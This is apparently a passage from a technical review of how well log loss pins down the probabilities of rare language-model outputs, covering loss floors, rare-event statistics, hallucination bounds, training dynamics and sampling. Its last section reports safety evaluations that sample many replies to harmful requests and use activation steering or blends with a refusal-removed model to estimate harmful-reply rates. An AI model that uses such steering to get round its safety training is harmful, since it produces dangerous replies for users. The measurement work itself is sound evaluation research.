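Hoffmann and colleagues estimated the floor at 1.693 nats per token. Besiroglu and colleagues reconstructed the same study and got 1.817, with a standard error of 0.03. The two estimates differ by 0.124 nats, about 600 million times the excess loss that would rule out the thousandfold overestimate. The standard error alone is about 150 million times that excess.

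The choice of formula matters even more. On Videau and colleagues' own runs, the estimated floor is 1.75 with the Chinchilla formula and 1.14 with theirs. On the Farseer runs, it drops from 0.45 to 0.03. None of the runs was large enough for the loss to level off, so the data cannot separate a constant floor from a term that is still falling very slowly. Videau and colleagues therefore do not conclude that the Farseer text has almost no randomness.

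Prediction accuracy gives only limited help in choosing between the formulas. Videau and colleagues tested both on larger models held out of the fit. On their own runs, the new formula had an average error of 0.7 percent, against 5.2 percent for the other. On Farseer the errors were nearly equal, at 2.3 and 2.5 percent, although the two floors differ by a factor of 15.

Even when the formula and the data are fixed, different curves can fit about equally well. Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026), in *Ambiguous Fits*, took four published sets of training runs and looked for all the Chinchilla curves that fit them at least as well as the one the standard procedure returns. Within each set, the most extreme of these curves gave estimates of the computing power needed to reach a given loss that differed by a factor of between 14 and 146. Better optimisation would narrow some of these ranges, but in an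 artificial example, the estimates from two curves within 1 percent of the best possible fit still differed by a factor of 75. These comparisons concern losses at larger scales, and estimating the floor requires extrapolating even further.

The floor also depends on how much preceding text the model is given, so an estimate made at one context length may not hold at another. *Large language models and the entropy of English* (Scheibner, Smith and Bialek, 2025) measured the loss of four language models on web text at increasing context lengths. The loss kept falling up to about 10,000 characters, with no sign of a plateau, though on poetry it seemed to level off. The paper notes that the web results are consistent with an old conjecture that the entropy per character eventually goes to zero, but the decline is much slower than earlier data suggested.

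When Ravanbakhsh and colleagues repeated their estimate with 512-byte contexts, the best model, Kimi-K2-Base, was 0.031 nats per byte above the extrapolated floor. At four to five characters per token, this is roughly 0.14 nats per token, or 70 nats over a 500-token completion. DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Base was 0.061 nats per byte above the floor, about four times its central estimate in their main analysis of web text.

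A model's average loss can equal the average entropy of its own predictions even when its probabilities are wrong, so this entropy is not a reliable estimate of the lowest achievable loss. For example, the two are equal for a predictor that uses only overall word frequencies. They would also be equal for a model that had all the true probabilities, and anyone can compute both. Scheibner and colleagues found that the two agree closely at long contexts for three of their four models, but they warn that accurate models are not the only possible explanation.

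Barkeshli and colleagues raise the more basic objection that the entropy of natural language has no intrinsic definition, because no true generative model exists to define the probabilities. On this view, a "true probability of one in a million" for a piece of human text depends on which process one imagines produced the data.

The problem disappears in distillation, where one model is trained on text generated by another. As Chen and colleagues point out, the true probabilities are then the teacher model's, which are available, so a researcher can compute the floor, the excess and the error on any particular completion.

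## How much data fixes a one-in-a-million probability

A model's probability for a rare output can be wrong by a factor of a thousand with little effect on its average loss. Counting how often the output appears in independent samples from the true distribution for one context, such as a log of human replies to one common request, can reveal the error.

### Samples needed in a single context

If an output has probability p, the chance that it never appears in n samples is (1 − p)ⁿ, or about e^(−np), which falls to 5 percent when np reaches 3. So if the output doesn't appear in n samples, we can say with 95 percent confidence that its probability is below 3/n. Ruling out a probability of one in a thousand at that confidence takes 3,000 replies without a harmful one, and ruling out one in a million takes 3 million.

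Statisticians call this the rule of three. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* describes its use in drug safety, where it sets an upper limit on the risk of a side effect that no patient in a trial had. The rule also works for a class of outputs, such as all harmful replies, if one defines the class before looking at the data. Covering 100,000 outputs at once raises the limit from 3/n to 14.5/n, because ln(100,000/0.05) is 14.5. The samples have to be independent, so a thousand copies of one web page count as one sample.

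Log loss gives the same numbers. On any set of samples, the difference between two models' total losses is the logarithm of their likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable one model makes the data than the other does. The entropy floor cancels out of this difference, so its value isn't needed. On each harmless reply, a model that gives the harmful completion a probability of one in a thousand has a loss 0.001 nats higher than a model that gives it the true probability of one in a million. After 3,000 harmless replies the gap is 3 nats, which makes the data e³, or about 20, times as probable under the true value.

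The gap grows by an average of D per sample, where D is the expected increase in log loss from the error, so it reaches 3 nats after about 3/D samples. The table gives 3/D for an output with a true probability of one in a million.

| Model's probability q | Error | D (nats per sample) | Samples for an average gap of 3 nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻³ | 1,000 times too high | 9.9 × 10⁻⁴ | 3,000 |
| 10⁻⁵ | 10 times too high | 6.7 × 10⁻⁶ | 450,000 |
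| 2 × 10⁻⁶ | twice too high | 3.1 × 10⁻⁷ | 10 million |
| 10⁻⁹ | 1,000 times too low | 5.9 × 10⁻⁶ | 500,000 |

About 10 million samples are usually enough to tell a probability of one in a million from two in a million. The output would occur about 10 times in the first case and 20 in the second. Picking the value that fits the data better gives the wrong answer about 8 percent of the time if the true probability is one in a million, and 10 percent of the time if it is two in a million. About 16 million samples reduce both error rates to roughly 5 percent.

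The average of 500,000 is misleading for the thousandfold underestimate, because all the evidence against that estimate comes from the rare harmful reply. One such reply favours the true value by a factor of 1,000, but 500,000 samples have a 60 percent chance of containing none. A 95 percent chance of seeing at least one requires 3 million samples. In this example, detecting the underestimate therefore takes a thousand times as much data as detecting the overestimate.

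Measuring the probability takes even more data. The relative standard error of an observed frequency is about 1/√(np), so estimating a one-in-a-million probability to within 10 percent takes about 100 occurrences, or 100 million samples.

In the previous section's example, the request made up one in 10,000 examples of 500 tokens each, and only an excess loss below 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ nats per token could rule out a thousandfold overestimate of the harmful reply's probability. But 10 trillion tokens of such data would contain 2 million replies to that request. The overestimate would add about 2,000 nats of loss over those replies, so the data would be about e²⁰⁰⁰ times more likely under the true probability. When a request is this common, the overestimate barely changes the average loss, but the data contain overwhelming evidence against it. Training may or may not make a network use that evidence.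 Two million replies would still be too few to measure the true probability, because the harmful reply would be expected only about twice, and there is a 14 percent chance that it would not occur at all.

### What an ideal learner does with unseen outputs

Suppose a learner starts out treating every value of p between 0 and 1 as equally likely. After n samples without the output, Bayes' rule makes each value's weight proportional to (1 − p)ⁿ, and the average of p under these weights is

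∫ p(1 − p)ⁿ dp / ∫ (1 − p)ⁿ dp = [1/((n + 1)(n + 2))] / [1/(n + 1)] = 1/(n + 2).

Laplace's rule of succession assumes a uniform prior over the output's probability. Under that prior, no other forecast has a lower expected log loss. After a million samples without the output, a learner using the rule gives it a probability of about one in a million. If the true probability is one in a billion, this estimate is a thousand times too high, even though the learner applied the rule correctly.

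Another reasonable learner might start with a 50 percent chance that the output is impossible and spread the other 50 percent evenly over all values of p. After the same n samples, its probability for the output is 1/(n + 2)². That is about 10⁻¹² after a million samples, which is a thousand times too low if the true probability is one in a billion. Both learners applied Bayes' rule correctly to the same data. The samples put an upper limit of about 3/n on p, and below that limit the estimate depends on the prior.

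Estimating how often a drug causes a rare side effect poses a similar problem. Regulatory guidance favours the rule of three for side effects that doctors report only after a drug reaches the market, but *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that this can overstate how often they occur.

Small overestimates can add up when there are many possible outputs. With k possible outputs and n samples, Laplace's rule adds one to every output's count and gives each output the probability (count + 1)/(n + k). Mourtada (2025) explains in *Estimation of discrete distributions in relative entropy* that this is the Bayesian posterior prediction if all distributions over the k outputs were equally likely at the start. Suppose there are 100,000 possible outputs, and a million samples leave 90,000 of them unseen. Each unseen output gets 1/1,100,000, slightly less than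 one in a million. Together they get 8.2 percent, so about one in twelve outputs drawn from these estimates would be one that never appeared in the million samples.

Adding a smaller constant reduces the total probability given to unseen outputs. The Krichevsky–Trofimov rule adds one half, which gives them 4.3 percent. Mourtada proposes setting the constant to the number of different outputs seen divided by the number possible. Here that is 0.1, which leaves 0.9 percent for the unseen outputs. The equal-odds prior was a bad choice for this example, because if it had been right, a million samples would almost never have missed 90,000 outputs.

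### Estimating the total probability of the unseen

A sample's missing mass is the total true probability of all outcomes absent from it. While breaking codes at Bletchley Park, Alan Turing and I. J. Good found a way to estimate it by dividing the number of outcomes that appear exactly once by the sample size.

For example, suppose a company's last 20 support requests included 9 password resets, 5 refunds, 3 address changes, and one each about a lost card, a missing invoice and a software bug. Three kinds of request appear once, so the estimated probability that the next request is of a new kind is 3/20, or 15 percent. This works because, if each request is set aside in turn, exactly three of the 20 are of a kind that doesn't appear among the other 19. Mossel and Ohannessian (2015) state this formally in *On the Impossibility of Learning the Missing Mass*. For any distribution, the average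 of the Good–Turing estimate from n samples equals the average missing mass after n − 1 samples.

In absolute terms, the estimate is close to the best possible. *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) shows that the estimate's expected squared error is at most 0.617/n for any distribution, and that no estimator can guarantee less than 0.25/n. With a million samples, the typical error is then at most about 0.0008. This guarantee is excellent if the missing mass is 10 percent, but it doesn't help if the missing mass is one in a million.

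*A Unified Framework for Probability Estimation of Data-Dependent Events* (2026) proves that the same 1/n rate applies to unseen outcomes with some fixed property, such as species with a particular anomaly. One could use this result for unseen replies that would count as harmful, but this guarantee is also about absolute error.

### Why relative accuracy needs assumptions

Mossel and Ohannessian proved that no estimator can learn the missing mass to relative accuracy for every distribution. Relative accuracy means that the ratio of the estimate to the truth approaches 1 as the data grow.

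Their proof starts from a distribution in which each outcome is half as probable as the one before: 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. It then splits every outcome after the first into a pair, giving one member a quarter of the original probability and the other three quarters, in either order. Suppose a sample contains every outcome up to and including the first member of some pair, and nothing after it. The missing mass is then the probability of the second member plus that of all later pairs. The later pairs together are as probable as this pair, so the missing mass is 1.25 times the pair's probability if the second member has the smaller share, and 1.75 times if it has the larger. These values differ by a factor of 7/5, but an estimator given only the sample must return the same number in both cases.

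For suitably chosen sample sizes, however large, such a sample occurs with a probability of at least 2 in 10,000, so more data doesn't remove the problem. But the theorem guarantees only that the relative error exceeds 0.0001 with a probability above 0.0001. Mossel and Ohannessian did not seriously try to improve these constants. The result rules out a universal guarantee but does not establish that estimators usually do badly.

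The relative error of a Good–Turing estimate depends on how many outcomes appear exactly once in the sample. In the halving distribution, this number averages about 1.4 at any sample size, so more data does not reduce the relative error. In a heavy-tailed distribution, where probabilities fall off slowly, as they often do in language, the number keeps growing with the data and the relative error goes to zero. Knowing a formula for the probabilities also helps. For example, if each outcome is known to be some fixed fraction as probable as the one before, the common outcomes are enough to estimate that fraction, and the formula then gives the probability of the rest. Both approaches require an assumption about the tail that the sample alone cannot establish.

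Even a perfect estimate of the missing mass would not give the probability of any one unseen output. If 90,000 unseen outputs have a total probability of 1 percent, their average probability is about one in 9 million, but a particular harmful completion among them could be a thousand times more or less probable.

### The loss left over after learning a whole distribution

A learner who wants all the probabilities in a context right at once needs much more data than one who only wants to exclude a single error. For an output that has appeared many times, the observed frequency has a variance of p(1 − p)/n. The output's share of the KL divergence is roughly the squared error divided by 2p, which averages (1 − p)/2n. Summing over k outputs gives an expected excess loss of

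(k − 1)/2n.

Mourtada states the classical theorem behind this formula, which is that as n grows with k fixed, 2n times the divergence approaches a chi-squared distribution with mean k − 1. With 100,000 outputs and a million samples, the formula gives 0.05 nats, although many of those outputs would be too rare for the approximation to be reliable.

Han, Niles-Weed and colleagues (2025) report in *Besting Good–Turing* that when the sample size n exceeds the number of outputs k, the smallest excess log loss any method can guarantee for every distribution is of order (k − 1)/n. Adding any fixed constant to the counts achieves that order. They consider such guarantees too pessimistic for real data, where methods that adapt to the pattern of the counts do much better.

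At this rate, about 50 million samples would bring the excess loss for 100,000 outputs down to 0.00099 nats, which is low enough to rule out the thousandfold overestimate. Counting harmful replies directly rules it out with 3,000 samples. Nearly all of the 50 million samples reduce small errors elsewhere in the distribution.

The average also leaves out unlucky samples. Mourtada worked out how large an excess has to be allowed for if a method is to stay within its limit with probability 1 − δ. For the best possible method, the limit is of order

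(k + ln k × ln(1/δ))/n.

The factor ln k in the second term comes from a rare output. Suppose again that there are a million samples and 100,000 possible outputs, and let δ be 5 percent. In one world, the first output always occurs. In another, some other output has a probability of 3/n, or three in a million. By the rule of three, 5 percent of samples from the second world contain only the first output. A learner with such a sample can't tell which world it came from or which of the 99,999 other outputs might occur. If the learner spreads a probability of 3/n evenly over those outputs, the one that does occur in the second world gets a probability 100,000 times too low. That error adds only 0.000035 nats to the expected loss.

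Mourtada adds more than one to each count to reach the best limit at very high confidence. This protects against severe underestimates in unlucky samples, but it raises the estimated probability of outputs that never occur.

When a few outputs are common and most are rare, Mourtada obtains much better bounds for the method that lets the data choose the constant. Each output that appears in the sample adds about 1/n to the bound, and each output with a probability near 1/n that happens not to appear adds at most about ln k/n. Outputs far rarer than 1/n hardly affect the bound, and the sample shows only that their probabilities are at most about 1/n. A near-optimal bound on the loss therefore allows almost any relative error in the estimates of those probabilities.

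Han and colleagues' own method also leaves these probabilities weakly constrained. It infers a prior from the pattern of counts and then applies Bayes' rule. They proved that its loss, unlike Good–Turing's, is close to the best any method could achieve in their setting. The proof requires adding a small amount to the estimated count of each unseen output, because the estimate could otherwise become exponentially small. This amount can be 1/k, 1/k² or 1 over any higher power of k, where k is the number of outputs. With 100,000 outputs, 1/k is 100,000 times as large as 1/k². In their experiments they added nothing, which made little difference to the results.

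### Facts that appear once

The same statistics give a lower limit on how often some language models make false statements. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* considers arbitrary facts that no one could work out from other facts, such as what someone had for lunch on a particular day. In its simplified setting, each training document contains at most one statement, and all the statements are true. By the Good–Turing estimate, the true statements missing from the data have a total probability close to the share of facts that appear exactly once.

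A well-calibrated model has to reserve about that much probability for statements it has not seen. But it has no means of telling the true ones from the far more numerous false ones, so nearly all of the reserved probability goes to falsehoods. With 99 percent probability over training sets, the result is

rate of false statements ≥ share of facts seen once − miscalibration − 300 × (number of facts / number of plausible falsehoods) − 7/√n.

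This version assumes that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true. If half of the lunch facts appear once, a calibrated model would invent about half of the lunches it describes. The bound cannot be much improved, because a simple learner nearly attains it. That learner takes a probability equal to the share of facts that appear once, spreads it evenly over all unseen statements, and spreads the rest evenly over the seen ones. The argument does not explain false statements about facts that appear many times, or about arithmetic, where a model can learn the rule.

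Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, extended the result to models that answer questions and can reply "I don't know". For example, they expect a model to get at least about 20 percent of birthday questions wrong before any further training if 20 percent of the birthday facts in its training data appear only once. The exact bound subtracts a term that shrinks slowly as the amount of data grows. For a perfectly calibrated model, the bound is 19 percent with a billion training examples but only 8 percent with a million.

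The bound requires the calibration assumption, because a model that always answers "I don't know" is never wrong. Kalai and colleagues need only a weak form of calibration. They take all the answers to which the model gives more than a certain probability, and compare the set's total probability under the model with its total under the true distribution. They show that the gap between these totals equals the slope of the log loss as the model's probabilities for the set are scaled up or down. If the gap is not zero, a simple rescaling lowers the loss, so training on log loss should make the gap small. Later training with other objectives can widen it again. They cite GPT-4, whose probabilities on multiple-choice questions closely matched its accuracy before reinforcement learning but matched it less closely afterwards.

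Log loss constrains this kind of calibration well when the total probability is large. An error of 20 percentage points in a set's probability adds at least 0.08 nats to the loss. But if the seen-once facts accounted for only a millionth of the answers, a model that made their total probability a thousand times too low would add only 0.0000059 nats. So the argument applies to groups of individually rare outputs whose total probability is large, such as wrong birthdays, but gives no useful limit for a single rare output.

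*Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025) found in controlled simulations that the rate of false statements rose roughly in line with the share of facts seen once in training, starting from about zero. Giving extra weight to 312 training examples, about 6 percent of the data, made the models less calibrated and in some cases halved the rate of false statements. It also raised the KL divergence, so the models that made fewer false statements were worse predictors.

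### Contexts that occur once or never

The sample sizes so far count samples from a single context, but most contexts in language never repeat. Merrill, Elazar and Smith (2024), in *Evaluating n-Gram Novelty of Language Models Using Rusty-DAWG*, searched the Pile, a training set of 334 billion tokens, for sequences from Reddit posts and scientific papers written after its cutoff date. Only 5 percent of the two-token sequences were new, but 98 percent of the ten-token sequences were. The longest run of tokens that ended at a given position in these texts and also occurred in the Pile averaged 4.74 tokens. In a much smaller data set, *How much do language models copy from their training data?* (2021) found that 31 percent of three-word sequences in the test text were new.

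A context of even a dozen tokens has usually occurred only once in the data, or not at all. Exceptions include short requests that thousands of people type in the same words, and boilerplate such as software licences. If a context has occurred once and the output didn't follow it, the 95 percent upper limit on the output's probability is 0.95, and Laplace's rule estimates that probability as one third. If the context has never occurred, there is no upper limit.

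Any useful constraint then has to come from other contexts. Older language models, which counted short word sequences, backed off to shorter contexts. If the last four words had occurred too rarely, the model used the last three, or two. Mossel and Ohannessian describe corrections of this kind, known as smoothing, as essential in practice, because test sentences often contain transitions that never occur in the training text. A shorter context supplies more samples, but it also mixes situations in which the output may have very different probabilities.

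Three million similar contexts that occur once each provide as much evidence about the probability of the harmful reply as one context that occurs 3 million times, if the reply is equally probable in all of them. The outcomes alone cannot confirm that it is, because if no context repeats, the reply appears equally often whether every context has a one-in-a-million chance of producing it or one context in a million always produces it. A learner can tell these cases apart only by finding something in the text that distinguishes the contexts where the reply occurs.

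## What trained language models do with rare outputs

Log loss allows large errors in the probabilities of rare outputs, but a trained model doesn't necessarily make them. Its probabilities also depend on how training changes the network's parameters and on what the network carries over from one context to another.

### The training signal

For each token in its vocabulary, a language model computes a score called a logit, z. Softmax turns the logits into probabilities by dividing each e^z by the sum of all of them. Gradient descent then changes the parameters in small steps, each proportional to the slope of the loss. In terms of the logits, the expected loss in one context is −Σ pz + ln Σ e^z, and its slope with respect to one output's logit is

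q − p.

If q is one in a thousand and p is one in a million, the slope is about 0.001. Once q has fallen to one in 100,000, the slope is only 0.000009, so training corrects the model much more weakly even though it still overestimates the output's probability tenfold.

Suppose that the logit is free, meaning that it is a parameter of its own and the other logits stay fixed. With p near zero and a step size of η, each step lowers z by ηq. For small q, lowering z by a small amount lowers q by q times that amount, so q falls by about ηq² per step. This means that 1/q rises by η per step, and after t steps

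q(t) = 1/(1/q₀ + ηt),

where q₀ is the starting probability. With q₀ = 0.1 and η = 0.1, reaching one in a thousand takes about 9,900 steps, and reaching one in a million takes about 10 million, a thousand times as many.

Underestimates take even longer to correct, because the slope can never be larger than p. If p is one in a million, it takes about 7 million steps at this step size to bring a thousandfold overestimate down to twice the true value, and about 69 million to bring a thousandfold underestimate up to half the true value. If the context makes up only a share f of the data, the average slope is multiplied by f, so the correction takes 1/f times as many steps.

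Developers usually train language models with Adam or a similar optimiser instead of plain gradient descent. Adam divides each parameter's step by a running average of the size of its recent gradients, so a parameter with tiny gradients still moves at a normal pace. If every step lowered the free logit by the same amount, reducing the output's probability from 0.1 to one in a million would take only 2.5 times as many steps as reducing it to one in a thousand.

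In *Heavy-Tailed Class Imbalance and Why Adam Outperforms Gradient Descent on Language Models*, Kunstner, Yadav and colleagues (2024) analyzed a simplified setting where each word has its own distinct input. They proved that under gradient descent with very small steps, the loss on a word falls in proportion to 1/(frequency × time), so rare words take longer to learn. Under sign descent, which uses only the sign of each gradient component and serves as their stand-in for Adam, the loss falls exponentially at a rate that does not depend on frequency. They also trained a small GPT-2 model on Wikipedia text. Plain gradient descent on small batches made little or no progress on the rarest words, while Adam made progress on words of every frequency. These experiments measured the loss on rare words when they occur, so they concern probabilities that start too low.

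An optimiser that moves the logits of rare outputs faster can replace an overestimate of their probabilities with an underestimate. If sign descent used one example per step, it would lower a one-in-a-million output's free logit 999,999 times for every time it raised it, and q would end up far below p. Adam's running averages and the large batches that developers use soften this effect.

### What outputs share

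The main objection to this calculation is that a model can't set each logit independently. It computes each logit by combining a vector for the token with a vector that the rest of the network computes from the context. Changing either vector affects many probabilities at once.

For example, thousands of tokens from other scripts should practically never follow "The meeting is on". Suppose 10,000 such tokens start with a total probability of 0.1, and one shared parameter moves all their logits together. The slope for that parameter is the set's total probability under the model minus its true total, so the formula for q(t) applies to the total. After 9,900 steps, the total is one in a thousand, and the average token in the set has a probability of one in 10 million. A free logit would need about 100 million steps to reach that probability. Training on other English sentences also lowers these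 tokens' logits, so a model can learn very low probabilities in a context it has never seen.

This is a strong argument against expecting errors everywhere in the tail. But the shared parameter doesn't change the proportions within the set, and shared structure can also wrongly raise an output's probability. *Truncation Sampling as Language Model Desmoothing* gives the example of a network that learns that "home" can appear where "house" appeared. This is usually right, but it would make "home" too probable after "The president returned to the White".

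The output layer adds a more general constraint. The true log probabilities form a table with a row for every context and a column for every token. The table's rank is the number of independent patterns needed to build its rows. If the output layer's vectors have D components, the model's table has a rank of at most D + 1. Finlayson, Koller and colleagues (2023) point out in *Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* that if the true table has a higher rank, the model must get some log probabilities wrong, however long it trains. D is often a few thousand, while vocabularies run to 50,000 tokens or more.

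Godey and Artzi (2026) show in *Lost in Backpropagation* that, despite this limit, a model can give the most likely token almost exactly the right probability, even when D is only 2. They cite another result that extends this to some distributions over several likely tokens. Any error the limit causes should therefore fall mostly on unlikely tokens, where log loss is least sensitive to it.

It is unclear how large that error is in practice. *Why do small language models underperform?* (2024) took trained models, froze everything except the output layer, and replaced that layer with versions of lower rank. Performance suffered noticeably only when the rank fell below about 1,000, whatever the size of the model. This suggests that the output layers of large models have higher rank than they need. But the paper measured performance by perplexity, which is e raised to the average log loss, so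 even large errors on rare outputs would barely change the result.

Godey and Artzi found a second problem in the same layer. During training, corrections to the logits have to pass back through it to reach the rest of the network. In five families of models, including Llama 3 and Qwen 3, they measured that between 95 and 99 percent of the correction, by size, was lost. Compared with the original correction, a larger share of what remained fell on tokens with low predicted probabilities, and that share looked like random noise.

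In another experiment, a small model was trained on an artificial language in which every text repeats a single symbol. With 131,072 symbols, the model failed to learn this pattern at any learning rate tested, although each symbol occurred about 300 times in the training data and the network could represent a correct solution. These results concern the training signal and don't show how wrong the final probabilities of rare tokens are.

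Hedging between cases that a model can't tell apart can also make it give rare outputs too much probability. *Truncation Sampling as Language Model Desmoothing* describes a language model as a mixture of the true distribution and a nearly uniform one. With a 5 percent weight on the uniform part and a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, every token gets a probability of at least about one in a million. A token that should appear once in a billion cases is then about a thousand times too probable. The paper uses this mixture as an idealisation to reason about sampling and does not test it directly.

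### A test with known probabilities

Researchers can measure a model's errors in the tail exactly when it learns from text that another model generated, as in distillation. In *Evaluating Distributional Distortion in Neural Language Modeling*, LeBrun, Sordoni and O'Donnell (2022) trained a GPT-2 model on 1.5 million sentences from the web and treated its output as an artificial language. They then trained new models on a million generated sentences and compared q with p on 500,000 others.

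The new models gave most of these sentences too little probability, and the error was larger for rarer sentences. Some underestimation is expected from any imperfect model, because the average of ln(p/q) over sentences drawn from the true distribution is the KL divergence, which is positive whenever p and q differ. The growth of the error with rarity is more informative. Rare sentences tend to be long, and small errors on each token add up, but LeBrun and colleagues found that the error grew faster with length than this would explain.

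Training further models on 30 million sentences, with new sentences in every round, reduced the error until it levelled off. For the medium-sized GPT-2, perplexity fell from 25.4 to 21.6, or about 0.16 nats per token. That makes a typical 20-token sentence roughly 26 times more probable, but the model still underestimated the probabilities of rare sentences. Models that had first been trained on ordinary text showed the same pattern.

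To find which strings received the probability missing from the test sentences, researchers applied up to 30 random edits to each sentence, swapping, deleting, inserting or replacing tokens, which produced 15 million damaged sentences. As the edits accumulated, the model went from underestimating the sentences' probabilities to overestimating them. It also overestimated the probabilities of most strings of random tokens. So a model can give too little probability to a well-formed sentence and too much to a garbled one, even when their true probabilities are the same.

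Almost any whole sentence is rare in this sense. In the artificial language, the probability of "so what's going to happen?" is about one in 36 million, and that of a remark about fisheries and a financial crisis is about 10⁻¹⁸. The experiment did not measure the probability of a rare type of reply to a common request. The largest model tested, GPT-2 Large, has 774 million parameters, and no one seems to have replicated the experiment on much larger models.

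### Errors that accumulate during generation

Evidence from larger models is less direct, and concerns how much implausible tokens degrade the text a model generates after them. *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (Cao, Valiant and Liang, 2025) measures this by comparing the entropy of a model's generations, which is the average of −ln q per token over text the model generates, with its log loss, which is the same average over human text. The two would be equal if the model had the true probabilities.

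The experiment covered 19 models with between 410 million and 72 billion parameters, on Wikipedia articles, short stories and solutions to programming problems. Each model continued 5,000 openings for up to 1,024 tokens. The log loss on human text stayed level or fell slightly as the text went on, but the entropy of the generated text kept rising. On articles and stories, entropy rose about as fast for large models as for small ones.

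Cao and colleagues explain this with a simple model of learning. Suppose that the token of rank i has a probability proportional to 1/i^α, and that a learner has seen m tokens. Whenever it generates a token that it saw only once, it derails and produces noise from then on. The chance of this at each step is the share of the sample made up of tokens seen once, the same quantity as the Good–Turing estimate of the missing mass. For large m, it is proportional to

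m^(1/α − 1).

If α is 1.5, the exponent is −1/3, and a tenfold cut requires a thousand times as much data. As α approaches 1, which is usually about its value for word frequencies in ordinary text, the exponent approaches zero and more data hardly helps, because a larger sample keeps turning up new rare words. The table compares the predicted exponents with those fitted to the gap between entropy and log loss as models get larger.

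| Data | α | Predicted exponent | Llama 2 and Pythia | Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia articles | 0.92 | 0.09 | about 0 | about −0.13 |
| Short stories | 1.11 | −0.10 | about 0 | about −0.13 |
| Program code | 1.5 | −0.33 | about −0.2 | about −0.35 |

Closing nine tenths of the gap would take a model about 50 million times larger at an exponent of −0.13, and about 700 times larger at −0.35. The match with the prediction is suggestive, but it rests on three data sets, and Cao and colleagues call for tests on more. They suspect that the newer families improve faster because developers now finish training on cleaner, less varied text.

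The gap shows that models trained only on log loss drift towards improbable text as they generate, but it doesn't measure how wrong the probability of any particular output is. Instruction tuning, the further training that turns such a model into a chatbot, lowered the entropy and raised the log loss on human text. In the largest tuned models, the entropy ended up below the log loss, which is the opposite error.

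### Cutting off the tail

Developers usually deal with a heavy tail when generating text by using truncation sampling, which sets the probabilities of unlikely tokens to zero and scales up the rest. Top-k sampling keeps a fixed number of the most likely tokens. Top-p sampling keeps the smallest set of the most likely tokens whose total probability reaches a chosen level, such as 95 percent.

*Truncation Sampling as Language Model Desmoothing* reports that top-p sampling raised GPT-2 Large's score from 0.845 without truncation to about 0.93, on a scale from 0 to 1 that measures how closely generated text resembles human text. But top-p sampling can remove quite likely words. After "Donald", GPT-2 Large gives "Trump" a probability of 0.96, so a 95 percent cutoff removes every other continuation. The paper proposes removing a token only if its probability is below both a fixed threshold and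 a second one that depends on how spread out the model's probabilities are. Human judges preferred long documents generated this way to those from top-p sampling by 53 to 40 percent.

Finlayson and colleagues show that a threshold can remove every token whose true probability is zero if the model never underestimates any token's log probability by more than some δ. The tokens that can occur then receive at least e^(−δ) of the probability in total. This leaves at most 1 − e^(−δ) for tokens with zero true probability, so any threshold above that level removes them. The result explains the reasoning behind truncation better than it explains truncation's success in practice, because the condition is very demanding. For a threshold of 0.0009, the condition requires that the model underestimate no token's probability by more than about 0.09 percent.

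A threshold also removes tokens that are rare but correct. *Truncation Sampling as Language Model Desmoothing* warns that this could stop a model from mentioning names or topics that are already rare. And if a model ranks a bad token above a good one, no threshold can remove the bad token and keep the good one. Finlayson and colleagues developed a method that can sometimes do this, by using the output layer's own parameters to work out which tokens must have a true probability above zero. In a pilot study, it did better than thresholds only when the researchers restricted sampling to nearly the most likely text.

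Truncation does not remove a rare completion made of likely tokens, such as the earlier example of twenty tokens with probability 0.5 each. If truncation removes 3 percent of the probability at each step and scales up the rest, this completion becomes 1.8 times more probable. Truncation also makes a model worse for estimating the chance of an accident, because it replaces small probabilities with zero.

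### How often models give harmful replies

A single run of the model gives the exact probability q of one given reply, but not the total probability of all harmful replies. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷⁰ possible replies of 100 tokens, so nobody can list all the harmful ones. The probability of one harmful reply is a lower bound on the total, but may be far below it.

The total therefore has to come from sampling. Angell and colleagues first used brute force, sampling 10,000 replies to each of 313 harmful requests from five chat models. The requests came from a standard test set and used no tricks to get around the models' safety training. Another language model judged which replies were harmful. The table compares the results with those of the usual test, which takes one reply per request, generated by always picking the most likely next token.

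| Model | Requests with a harmful reply, one reply each | Requests with at least one in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

At this scale, a judge that wrongly flagged one harmless reply in 10,000 would find at least one "harmful" reply for 63 percent of requests. Olmo's low figure suggests that the judge is usually more accurate than that, but Angell and colleagues acknowledge that judges can make mistakes.

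Brute force is too expensive for routine use, so they turned to importance sampling. They made an unsafe version of each model by adding a vector to its internal activations, which they computed from the difference between its activations on safe and unsafe examples. The unsafe version gives harmful replies often. They then weighted each harmful reply by how much less probable it is under the original model. If r(x) is the unsafe version's probability for reply x, the estimate from k samples is

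(1/k) × Σ q(x)/r(x), summed over the harmful replies.

For example, a harmful reply that is 10,000 times less probable under the original model than under the unsafe version counts as one ten-thousandth of a reply. The estimate is right on average as long as the unsafe version can produce everything the original can. To keep the two models' outputs similar, the researchers mixed the unsafe version with the original, or let the original take over after the first few tokens.

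This matched the brute-force results with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. They could estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000 from 500 samples, where ordinary sampling would have a 95 percent chance of finding nothing. Some of their estimates are far smaller, down to 5 × 10⁻¹², and 10,000 ordinary samples cannot check those. Such an estimate will usually be too low if the unsafe version rarely produces the kind of harmful reply that the original is most likely to give. (Scoring estimates this small takes a loss that responds to ratios, such as those in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*.)

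In *Predicting Rare LLM Failures with 30× Fewer Rollouts*, Pernice and Aranguri (2026) blended the logits of Qwen 3 4B with those of a version that no longer refuses requests. As the blend moved towards the original model, the logarithm of the rate of harmful replies fell roughly in a straight line, so they measured the rate where it was high and extended the line to the original model. This method identified which requests would get a harmful reply at least once in 100,000 attempts as well as ordinary sampling did, with up to 30 times fewer samples. They observed the straight line in one pair of models and warn that it may not hold elsewhere.

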